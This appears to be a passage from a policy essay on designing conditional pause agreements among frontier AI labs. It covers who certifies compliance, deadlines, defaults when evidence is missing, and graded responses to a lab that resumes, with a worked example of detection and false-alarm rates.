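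Alexander (2026) would object to the timing. *Against SURA* says safety-minded labs should use their joint lead at the last moment, when they could do alignment research with AI systems close to superintelligence. A lab that uses three months of its lead now to test whether its rivals will pause won't have those months later. But Irving's lab would resume if nobody followed, and Irving points out that Alexander admits he is arguing against a weaker version of the idea.

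Mowshowitz, writing before Irving, took a position between them. He accepted that extreme forms of unilateral stopping could damage the fallback plan for a world without a global pause. He expected reasonable forms to help even that plan, but admitted he wasn't sure whether they would help or harm it. He didn't discuss a pause that ends automatically.

The most serious difficulty with Irving's plan is that the lab must again judge ambiguous evidence when it decides whether to resume. For example, it may be unclear whether a rival that cancels one training run but starts another has followed the lab's lead. Rivals can also wait out a pause that they expect to be short. Even so, Irving's plan seems better than a vague conditional promise, under which confusion means that nobody ever stops. By the time labs argue about who has followed, the first lab has already stopped for a known period, which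 gives the rest something definite to copy.

### The case for leaving it vague

A vague condition does make signing easier, since a lab that wants two partners and a lab that wants four can endorse the same sentence and postpone their disagreement. Negotiators may need this vagueness at first, because a public argument over whether Meta or Moonshot counts could end the talks before the labs have agreed on anything.

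A vague standard, such as a duty to stop "frontier development", is also harder to game than a fixed compute limit, because a company can train a model just under the limit. A precise rule may also become outdated. In its policy, Anthropic says that detailed lists of protections for future models have proved too rigid, so it now prefers to describe the kind of safety argument that a developer must make. A pause defined in 2023 by the size of pretraining runs would have missed most of the progress that came from step-by-step reasoning.

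These are good reasons to be flexible about what has to stop, but much weaker reasons to be flexible about how many labs must join or when the pause starts, because a number of signatures doesn't become obsolete when somebody invents a new training method. Drivers can accept a rule against "careless" driving because a court decides what was careless. If each driver decided, the rule would restrain only those who were already careful.

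Exact wording doesn't prevent every dispute either. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said the extra days had improved the results, but it also had to clarify an ambiguous definition of the interval. Anthropic had written this rule for itself, with no rival looking for a loophole. Even a well-drafted pause agreement needs somebody to interpret it.

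### Who decides, and what happens if they can't tell?

Four additions would fix most of these problems, and each works best alongside the others:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A named body that makes the determination | Each lab judging its rivals in its own favour | The body lacks access or depends on one of the labs |
| A deadline | Endless waiting for the last signature | Labs delay until just before it |
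| A default when evidence is missing | Silence or secrecy settling the question | The default favours whoever hides the most |
| A graded response to one defection | One violation or rumour ending the whole pause | A weak response makes defection profitable |

The body could be an auditor, a government agency or a panel that the parties choose. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate, and the same third parties could certify a pause. The body could also notify every lab on the same day so that they all have the same trigger, much as developers receive notice of a failed test in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*.

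The agreement needs an expiry date for the offer and a deadline for the body's decision. Without that deadline, the body could block the pause by never deciding. A fixed end date for the pause, which the parties could choose to extend, would also let a lab leave without having to find an excuse.

Missing evidence should have different effects before and after the pause begins. Before it begins, no lab should have to stop until the body has confirmed that the others are bound, because few boards would sign the agreement otherwise. Once it has begun, the pause should continue while the body investigates an allegation, and a lab that refuses to admit the investigators should count as having resumed. Otherwise the lab with the most to hide would benefit most from the uncertainty. Anthropic's delay clauses include only the first rule, since they don't require the company to delay while the evidence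 is unclear.

A higher standard of proof can make a pause much less likely to end on a false alarm. Suppose that each of five pausing labs has a 5% chance each month of triggering a false alarm. If any alarm ends the pause, there is about a 79% chance that a false one will end it within six months. If the body requires two independent sources to agree, each with the same 5% error rate, the chance falls to about 7%.

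But requiring two sources makes real violations harder to prove. If each source independently catches a cheat 80% of the time, both will do so only 64% of the time. In the earlier five-lab example, a 64% chance of discovery would still deter cheating when all five labs pause, which required 58%, but not when only four do, which required 78%. A smaller group would need better inspectors or have to accept more false alarms.

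If a lab really has resumed, the others need not all resume at once. They could give it two weeks to stop again, then restart only the same kind of work, and end the pause only if the lab still refused to stop. The false report about B would then lead to a two-week investigation instead of three labs leaving the pause. Labs that had wanted four partners would have to accept three for those two weeks, so the agreement must say so before they sign.

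The others can't respond too slowly, however. If the payoffs in the five-lab example are monthly, a lab that resumes gets 12 a month instead of 5 until the others react, and nothing after they have all resumed. With *m* months of the pause left, resuming is profitable if the others take more than 5*m*/12 months to react. The others have two and a half months to react at the start of a six-month pause, but only about 25 days when two months are left. A fixed 30-day investigation would be quick enough at first but too slow for roughly the last ten weeks, so the time allowed should shrink as the end date approaches.

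With these additions, Anthropic could replace its June sentence with, for example, a commitment to stop all training above a stated capability level for six months from 1 March 2027 if a named auditor certifies by 15 February that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have signed the same commitment. The four companies might refuse, and antitrust lawyers would want the government's approval first, but everyone would know on 16 February whether Anthropic had to stop.
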